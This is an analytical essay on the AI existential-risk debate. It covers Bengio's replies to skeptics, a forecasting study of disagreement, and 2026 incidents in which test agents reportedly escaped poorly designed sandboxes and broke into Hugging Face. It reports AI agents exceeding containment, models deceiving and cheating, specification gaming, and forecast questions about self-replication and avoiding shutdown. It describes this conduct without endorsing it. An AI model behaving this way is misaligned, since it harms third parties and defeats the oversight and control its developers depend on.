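Most skeptics first argue that superhuman AI is far off. The strongest version of this objection is that researchers keep finding new obstacles behind the ones they thought were last, and that nobody can write safety rules for a machine they don't yet understand. Bengio replied that he "used to think exactly like this". ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, with 95% confidence. He agreed that important pieces were missing, but argued that well-funded groups were working on all of them and that governments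 need years to pass laws and negotiate treaties.

In 2024 Bengio described the missing breakthrough as a way to combine GPT-4's knowledge with AlphaGo's planning ability. He added that a machine could be dangerous without matching people at everything. If it equalled the best AI researchers, one company could run hundreds of thousands of copies and might go from human-level to superhuman AI in months.

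This reply succeeds against anyone who is sure there is plenty of time, but it supports Bengio's own forecast less well. A big surprise is normally a reason to be less confident about dates, yet his range became narrower as well as earlier. The point matters less now that LeCun has himself talked about human-level AI within five to ten years.

LeCun's main objection is that engineers will build in safeguards. Bengio answers it best in the 2024 essay, arguing that people can't write down everything they find unacceptable, so they give the machine a goal G and an approximate safety specification S. This works if the machine can easily achieve G without violating any reasonable reading of S. If the two conflict, the machine has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find plans that obey the wording of S but not its purpose.

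Suppose a factory's owners tell a system to cut costs by 2% without harming the workers. It can probably find a cheaper supplier. If they ask for 40%, nearly every harmless plan falls short, and the system may choose a terrible one that their definition of harm leaves out. The same problem applies to LeCun's design, because his guardrails are a form of S. The example doesn't show how often people will set goals hard enough to create this conflict, though competing companies have an obvious reason to.

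Bengio also answers Mitchell's view that intelligence can't be separated from goals. He points out that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, and that a machine can be given winning at Go as its only goal. Mitchell could accept the Go example without changing her view, because her claim is about machines with broad common sense. Bengio's observation that people readily take on new goals, as employees and politicians do, is more relevant to her claim.

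Bengio has another reply to LeCun that doesn't depend on whether safe design is possible. In the FAQ, he was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman systems that answer questions and have no goals. But someone could then write a simple program that uses such a system's answers to pursue a goal. Programmers had already done this to ChatGPT with a tool called Auto-GPT. One safe design therefore isn't enough if other people can build unsafe ones. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio*, a LessWrong page about the rogue-AI post, welcomed this as a point "in want of a champion".

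LeCun usually answers that people won't build a machine they know to be unsafe. Bengio replies by citing the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The example shows that clever people will take such a gamble, but it also slightly weakens Bengio's argument, because the physicists judged the danger correctly.

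### Good machines against bad ones

At the Munk Debate, LeCun said that good people would have the more powerful AI because there are more of them and they have more money. Bengio's imaginary skeptic adds that restricting access would reduce the variety of safe systems available to fight a rogue one.

Bengio finds two flaws in this. A well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved machine, for the reasons above. And even if most machines are good, the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence. A rogue AI could choose a weapon that favours the attacker, such as a pathogen that it prepares in secret and releases everywhere at once. Armies have mostly avoided such weapons because a pathogen can mutate and kill the side that used it, but it can't infect a machine. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months,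 so the attacker's head start could matter more than the good machines' large majority.

This disproves the claim that the majority must win, but it doesn't show that the attacker would win. A rogue system would still have to get the pathogen made, which Ng expected to be much of the difficulty. Bengio agrees with much of the objection. He wrote in the FAQ that a large and varied set of safe AIs of similar ability should help, and he wanted international organisations to build some.

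Bengio worried most about a sudden advance that would put one group's system far ahead of all the others, leaving its handlers with "something like dynamite in their hands". He thought society would have a chance to adapt if progress were slow enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about the speed of progress, as a reader of LeCun's argument with Yudkowsky had also concluded.

### Attention, incumbents and rivals

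Some people asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it took attention away from harms AI is already causing. Their best argument is that those harms have identifiable victims and that legislators have little time. Bengio answered that the droughts climate change is already causing don't lead anyone to ignore future sea-level rise. He also said that press coverage of extinction risk was doing more than any earlier effort to help address present harms, because it was speeding up the political discussion of regulation. He mentioned recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak.

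That at least gives the dispute some evidence, which the Munk Debate speakers had failed to do, although a declaration isn't a law. The climate comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. Droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. Audits might likewise catch both bias and dangerous abilities, as he argues, but limiting superhuman systems doesn't help someone denied a loan by a biased program. In 2024 Bengio wrote that he would understand the request for silence if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. This asks too much of them, since they only need to show that the time would be better spent on something else.

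Bengio is least convincing on the charge that alarm serves established companies. When the skeptic in the FAQ calls the discussion hype for the benefit of a few experts and firms, Bengio replies that superhuman AI may arrive within a decade and that more than 100 professors signed the extinction statement. He agrees that rules mustn't concentrate power further. But Ng's better argument was that even a sincere and correct warning can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and Bengio doesn't answer it in the FAQ.

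Bengio makes a stronger case in 2024, arguing that rising training costs will leave only a handful of organisations able to build the most advanced systems, whether or not they publish them. He would put independent scientists and representatives of the public on these organisations' boards, and let trusted outside researchers study the code under supervision. These measures could restrain a monopoly, but they wouldn't help a start-up that depends on free models. Bengio thinks elected governments should decide when a model has become too dangerous to publish, and he compares publishing such a model to publishing the DNA sequence of a deadly virus.

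He also returns the accusation, writing that people who oppose regulation often have a financial or personal interest in moving fast. That may be true, but like Ng's version, it doesn't show that the people accused are wrong.

The last political objection is that caution is futile when rivals are racing. If the democracies slow down, China may get ahead, and nobody can easily verify a treaty about software, which is easy to change and hide. Bengio calls this "a tragic dilemma". He replies that a rogue AI would ignore borders, so each side benefits if the other's research is safe, and that governments can afford to fund both safety and capability. For verification, he suggests advanced chips that run only approved code, since very few companies are involved in making such chips. He admits that this would fail if someone found a vastly cheaper way to train AI, and that companies would also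 have to protect finished systems from theft.

The point about borders gives two governments a reason to sign an agreement, but gives neither a reason to slow down alone. A country that did so would fall behind and still face the danger from its rival's machine. The agreement would also require both governments to believe in the danger, which the skeptics dispute. Bengio's reply shows that a treaty is worth trying for, but not what a government should do if the attempt fails.

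### Unlikely and uncertain

At the Munk Debate, Mitchell asked for scientific evidence of an existential threat. Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk, but he distinguishes unlikely scenarios from uncertain ones. He thinks that people should investigate the unclear details of a plausible scenario before they dismiss it. The distinction is a good one, because a doctor who doesn't know what is in an unlabelled bottle has no grounds to think it harmless.

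In 2024 Bengio goes further and says that people should have "very strong evidence" before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. He calls it an "indisputable fact" that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI behave as its developers intend. LeCun has a proposal but admits that nobody has built it, so he can hardly dispute this, though he can object to what Bengio infers from it, because nobody knows how to make any machine safe until somebody builds it. Bengio has moved the burden of proof to the skeptics and needs a reason for doing so.

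Bengio argues for precaution because of the size of the possible loss. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and f the fraction by which a precaution reduces the probability. The precaution is worth taking if p × f × L is greater than its cost.

Suppose that a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would delay medical advances that save 10 million lives a year. With eight billion people alive, the longest delay worth accepting depends on the risk at the start:

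| Starting risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by the measure | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 million | 4 years |
| 1% | 8 million | about 10 months |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | about a month |
| 1 in 10 million (Ng's figure for an AI takeover) | 80 | about 4 minutes |

Bengio would rather find a cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's life, and in the top row he is clearly right. He also writes that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid a grave danger even when they aren't sure it exists. In the bottom row, decision theory falls far short of supporting that principle. Bengio and Ng could use the same method and give opposite advice, so the method can't settle their disagreement about p.

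Another well-known weakness of the calculation is that anyone can enlarge L. If L also includes people who would otherwise be born, and they outnumber the living by a million to one, even Ng's figure justifies a delay of eight years. With a big enough loss, a tiny probability can justify almost anything. Blaise Pascal's wager is the extreme case, where an infinite loss makes it rational to act as if God exists at any probability above zero.

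Bengio replies that the risk isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. He adds that nobody has to treat the loss as infinite, because many lesser disasters would also be unacceptable. This is a good answer if the true figure is anywhere near 5%, but he doesn't always rely on that. In the same essay he says that the stakes would demand attention even if the probability were low, and in 2026 he said that "[e]ven a 1% chance" of something going really badly was unacceptable to him (Wiblin, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). A 1% chance is still far too high to make this a Pascal-style argument, but his appeal to a "low" probability sets no lower limit and so remains open to that objection.

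In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter with past cases, theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and forecasts of asteroid strikes can rely on well-tested physics, but extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

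A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. Someone who habitually gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance could therefore look excellent for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such figures.

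Bengio had said that the survey couldn't be the only basis for policy, though he trusted it to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-term predictions. The criticism weakens his reply to the Pascal's wager objection more than his overall case, because a government that rejects every estimate still has to choose between acting and waiting, and both carry risks.

A reader of AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, wrote that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. But the reader didn't think this showed that governments should restrict AI. Both f and p in the formula are uncertain. Bengio assumes that his precautions would reduce the risk, but a badly designed one might drive research into secrecy and increase the risk. In that case, a higher estimate of the danger would strengthen the case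 for rejecting the precaution.

### Answers and updates

None of the leading skeptics seems to have published a point-by-point reply to either catalogue. The closest is the Facebook argument of October 2023, which drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Bengio wrote there that nobody yet understood how to design AI that was both safe and powerful, and he compared publishing such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that people should design for safety instead of imagining catastrophes, that a lot of money was already going into this, and that AI was meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. His last point doesn't answer Bengio, because a designer's purpose doesn't limit what other people do with a machine. LeCun's answers in the thread also don't address the argument about G and S, which Bengio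 published nine months later.

Other researchers on Bengio's side have written little of this kind. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), which Bengio wrote with Hinton and others, argues for action rather than listing objections and replies. An older example, MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, responds to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had tried to refute Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* by surveying his colleagues. It objects that Etzioni counted opinions and ignored the book's argument. The objection is fair, and skeptics could make a milder version of it about Bengio's use of the 5% survey.

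Bengio has since revised parts of his case. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he named three kinds of catastrophe: chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. By including the second, he gave the skeptics' worry about monopoly equal standing with his own. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel.

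When the report came out in February 2026, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By then, researchers had seen early signs that some leading models could deceive, cheat and recognise their own situation. This strengthens his reply to people who ask for evidence, since he no longer has to rely on thought experiments for the early steps of the argument. However, these signs are evidence of misbehaviour, not of an ability to cause extinction. Bengio has become more confident that the problem is real, but Goldman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that he had also grown more optimistic that researchers could solve it through safe design.

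### What writing allowed

Bengio had six minutes to open at the Munk Debate. On his website he had room to concede that AI still lacked important pieces, that people could probably build a safe system without goals, and that treaties might fail. Those concessions might have sounded like defeat on stage. Readers can also judge each reply separately. LeCun's supporters, for example, could accept the reply about safeguards and reject the one about incumbents, whereas the audience in Toronto could only vote for or against the motion.

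The drawback is that Bengio wrote both the skeptic's part and his own. In the FAQ, he thanks 22 people for comments on the draft, including Russell but not LeCun, Ng or Mitchell. His invented skeptic says it is "enough" to give a machine a reward function that specifies what people want. LeCun would have insisted on guardrails, planning and years of gradual testing, and in a live debate he could have said so immediately. The invented skeptic also never asks a follow-up question, so nobody presses Bengio on why his forecast narrowed or what a country should do if its rival refuses to sign.

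Bengio's own history is a reason to doubt that a text alone can persuade skeptics. Before 2023, he had read several books about AI safety and talked to people who worked on it, but he didn't take the arguments seriously. He says that changed after he used ChatGPT and began to think about his children's future.

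## A forecasting experiment in which each side tried to persuade the other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave 22 people eight weeks to question each other's views on AI risk. Half of them thought AI was quite likely to destroy humanity this century, and the other half thought this very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

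### The tournament that came first

The institute had already run a similar but larger experiment, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

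The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that they had to divide their attention between AI and a dozen other questions. Other readers suspected the experts of spending too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test these explanations, using fewer people and giving them much more time on a single subject.

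### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, it wanted 11 people likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

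The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on existential risk from AI. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both sides argued on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one opponent, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week.

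They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the study defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The estimates therefore leave out a future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they can't correct, which proponents would also call an existential catastrophe.

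| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The experiment had no comparison group that followed the news without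 debating, so nobody can say how much of the five points came from the discussions.

Five of the skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Their median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so it would be misleading to say that the arguments made them more worried as a group.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the skeptical case much as the skeptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical, and people have controlled dangerous technologies before. The skeptics correctly named rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and commercial pressure as reasons for concern. This counts against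 Alexander's explanation, although some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary omitted the concerned group's argument that *survival* requires many things to go right. The omission matters because Ng and others reach low estimates by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that a disaster requires. If there are five steps, each with an 80% chance, the probability of disaster is about 33% (0.8⁵) if disaster requires all five, but about 67% if survival does. Two people could understand every step equally well and still disagree about which outcome requires many steps.

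### Measuring a crux

Byrnes had proposed cruxes for LeCun and Mitchell after watching them debate. Here, the participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas, then turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers worked out the remaining number from the formula

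P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

where U is an existential catastrophe and C is the event in question.

They then calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much a person can expect the answer to change their forecast, and its "value of discrimination", which is how much closer two people can expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the value of information for 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

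The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. The study illustrates the question's effect using the pair with the median result: "Blake," a skeptic, and "Yael," a concerned participant.

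| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chance of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To estimate the future gap, the researchers combined the two people's probabilities for the finding using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or roughly 21.6 points, about one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues, who use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, report an expected gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%.

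If the testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Their forecasts would move closer only if the testers found nothing and Yael became less worried. If Blake accepted Yael's 31.5% chance of the finding, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. Yael's current forecast is already the average of the two forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so she can't expect to end up less worried. The one-point reduction comes from Blake thinking the finding is less likely than she does. It's therefore not surprising that no single question closed much of the gap.

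Blake is also harder to persuade than most skeptics. The median skeptic would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if testers found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would. Skeptics who had discounted weeks of theoretical argument were therefore prepared to respond to a demonstration. Even after such a finding, the median skeptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

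Some questions that seem central to the dispute mattered very little. One was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing the convergent subgoals that Russell and LeCun had argued over in 2019. Such examples would not change the median forecast in either group. A concerned participant thought they would be too easy to produce, and a skeptic thought they would only show that people shouldn't trust AI to act by itself. The wording may partly explain this, since participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question.

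Each group's most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would make no difference to them. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group was more willing to learn from the superforecasters, though it still trusted its own experts more.

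### This century and the next thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. Doubts like Mitchell's about whether such machines are coming therefore explain little of the disagreement, which was about what the machines would do. The median estimate of the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics.

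The difference shrank when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being, whether the harm came from people misusing AI or from the AI itself.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
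| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

Some of this agreement arises because the new question also counts disasters from which humanity could recover, and nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 3023. Still, the answers show that many of these skeptics expected serious trouble eventually. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, although three of the 11 skeptics said this would never happen.

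The skeptics expected a long delay after AI becomes so capable because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and society might decide not to use the technology. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. LeCun similarly expects people to hold back machines they can't make safe.

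Many of the skeptics nevertheless thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". Ng's position is very different, and the skeptics' median estimate of 0.12% was 12,000 times his figure for an AI takeover. Bengio had suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Russell might roughly agree on the odds but differ on how much risk was acceptable. In this experiment the two groups were far apart on the odds, but at least some skeptics shared their opponents' view that even a small risk called for action. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast, likewise attributes disagreements about AI risk mainly to different causal models and forecasts rather than to moral conflict.

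### What 22 people can show

The sample is too small for precise estimates, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the results can't be used to estimate how common either view is. Most of the skeptics were generalists. Blake, asked to forecast the price of computing power, invited corrections because the subject was "completely outside of my area of expertise". LeCun is confident partly because he believes he knows how to design a safe machine, so a superforecaster's response to new evidence is a poor guide to how he would respond.

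Paying participants by the hour is another limitation, because they earned the same whether or not they kept an open mind. Still, people who agree to eight weeks of supervised argument with their opponents are probably more willing than most to reconsider, which makes the small change in their estimates more striking.

The study removed several possible reasons why the public exchanges failed. Participants didn't have to win over an audience in Toronto or followers on X, the published report uses aliases, and they had weeks to think before replying. Moderators kept insults to a minimum. The institute also compared each person's first and last estimates, which the organizers of the Munk Debate hadn't done. Most of the disagreement remained, so more civility and time would probably not have been enough to settle the argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky.

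Adversarial collaborations in other fields also often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies that could show when each side was right, but the participants in the AI project had no such test of what will happen by 2100.

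One reader of the institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people selected for their good predictions, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. That failure is reasonable evidence against the highest risk estimates. But most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and it isn't clear how well that skill carries over to questions about the next 77 years.

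### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the earlier tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

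This counts against skeptics who expect the world to change slowly, but on the full set of questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, and both groups overestimated how fast climate technology would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't show whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

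The surprise about mathematics also needn't change a skeptic's estimate of extinction risk. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win the gold medal in 2035, ten years later than one did, but the skeptics in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI by 2100. They doubted that it would escape human control and kill everyone. The question about copying, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown is more relevant to that doubt, and its deadline is the end of 2030.

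## How skeptics read the rogue-agent incidents of 2026

The skeptics in the forecasting project barely changed their views after weeks of theoretical argument, but the median skeptic expected to become ten times as worried if testers found that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Proponents therefore had some reason to hope that real incidents would persuade people whom arguments hadn't, and the incidents in the summer of 2026 were a test of this.

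In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI developers sincerely believe their work could "kill us all" before the decade is out. His post reached 150 million views, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development. He said that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026).

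### LeCun and the leaky sandboxes

LeCun had dismissed a related warning that spring, after Anthropic reportedly withheld a model called Mythos over cybersecurity concerns. He wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to BusinessToday's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. The attack on Hugging Face made AI hacking harder to treat as imaginary, though it didn't prove Anthropic right about Mythos, because the agents belonged to a different company.

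In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes (isolated test environments) were "leaky and horribly designed". He gave the same explanation in Seoul on 12 October, blaming companies with too little cybersecurity experience, according to the newspaper 서울신문 (*지미 리 “소버린 AI 핵심은 ‘모델’ 아닌 ‘운영’*, 2026).

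People who are far more worried than LeCun accept much of this diagnosis. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had that same week named the labs' weak grasp of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in Perfil, remarked that LeCun and Bessent agreed on the cause but drew opposite conclusions, LeCun that there was nothing to fear and Bessent that companies should answer for what happened.

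Taken literally, LeCun's account is also close to Russell's coffee robot, which does exactly what its designer asked and causes trouble because of what the designer left out. If OpenAI's agents were only doing their task when they broke into another company, the task as given didn't rule out something that nobody wanted. Proponents call that misalignment. LeCun would answer that the mistake was in the containment, not the objective, but containment only matters when an agent has a reason to get past it.

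His diagnosis is harder to reconcile with his own earlier case for calm. In 2019 he thought it was a fantasy that designers would build superintelligent machines without safeguards, and in 2023 he expected engineers to test early systems in isolation. By his account in 2026, one of the world's leading AI companies had built agents able to break into a real business and had then isolated them badly. These agents weren't superintelligent, so this isn't the scenario he dismissed in 2019. But his case for calm depended mostly on designers being competent, and he can no longer take that for granted.

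LeCun also deserves some credit. He has said since 2023 that language models are intrinsically unsafe, and he repeated it to Bengio in February 2026. Misbehaving agents built on language models are roughly what we would expect if he is right. In Seoul, though, he sounded more relaxed about them. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a report for the Korean news site inews24, quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. Perhaps he meant that engineers can patch an unsafe design well enough for current uses. But the July incident was about what an agent did, and controlling that is a different job from fine-tuning what a model says.

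### Too limited to be dangerous

LeCun also argued that the technology can't do what Amodei fears. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said that language models are very limited and aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He added that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over.

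박 reports him as saying that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) also reports him as granting that language models excel at predictable tasks such as coding, while robots still can't match a ten-year-old child. The exception for software is important here because breaking into a computer system is largely a software task, and an agent that can't clear a dinner table can still do it. The systems that run banks and hospitals are as exposed to good code as Hugging Face was.

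Other skeptics that autumn also pointed to the limits of the technology. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that a later model will surpass people in the same sense. He also complained that Pinker had seemed to doubt further progress at each stage since 2019.

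That complaint is fair if he has Pinker's record right, but it concerns forecasts of AI's abilities. The July incidents showed that an AI system well short of superintelligence can get past its limits and do harm. They didn't show that such a system could defeat humanity, which would take much more, and the skeptics' doubts about ability are still relevant to that question.

### Planes and hammers

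Ng's first recorded comments on the warnings came before his first on the break-in. In a Bloomberg TV interview on 17 September, he said he had been "quite dismayed over the past two weeks" by a new "wave of PR", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. He accepted that AI brings real risks, including in cybersecurity, and wanted the industry to work on "practical engineering problems". Constantin compared these remarks with Ng's 2023 statement to the Senate forum and found that the wording had "barely moved".

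In New Delhi on 22 October, he described the Hugging Face incident as "engineering problems to be solved" (NDTV Profit, 2026). He credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously since the incident, and said there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems".

In the same remarks he compared AI to aviation, which engineers made safe by fixing one fault after another. The July incident fits the comparison fairly well, because something failed, people learned of it, the company tightened its precautions, and Hugging Face survived.

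The comparison with aviation leaves out the size of the next failure. The expected harm in a year is the number of failures multiplied by the damage per failure. The death toll of a plane crash is limited by how many people are on board and on the ground below, so aviation became safer almost automatically as crashes became rarer. Suppose that AI companies halve the number of escapes every year, while more capable agents do three times as much damage per escape. Expected harm then rises by half each year, and after five years it is more than seven times as high. If damage per escape grows by only 50% a year, the same reduction in escapes cuts expected harm by a quarter each year, and Ng is right. His argument holds only if reliability improves faster than damage per escape grows. He may think it will, but he can't infer that from the history of aviation, because passenger jets didn't become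 several times more destructive every year.

LeCun went further in Seoul, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets as long as people set proper safety standards. Proponents could fully agree with that statement, but they would point out that aviation regulators must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground it afterwards, whereas LeCun has wanted governments not to regulate research and development.

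Ng's second comparison was with a hammer. He said nobody blames the hammer when somebody dents a wall with it, and he warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". He also saw no sense in efforts to "ascribe AI with a soul". The warning is a good one, because a company whose product breaks into another firm shouldn't avoid responsibility by calling the product rogue. This is consistent with Ng's opposition to California's SB 1047, at least in the Hugging Face case. He objected to holding developers responsible for what strangers do with a model, and here OpenAI was running the agents itself.

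But who should be held liable is a separate question from what will happen next. If a dog bites a child, the owner is liable, but the dog's temperament still matters for preventing another bite. A hammer stays where it is left, whereas OpenAI's agents took many steps that no person individually chose, which is why the company needed a sandbox.

### Marcus's missing step

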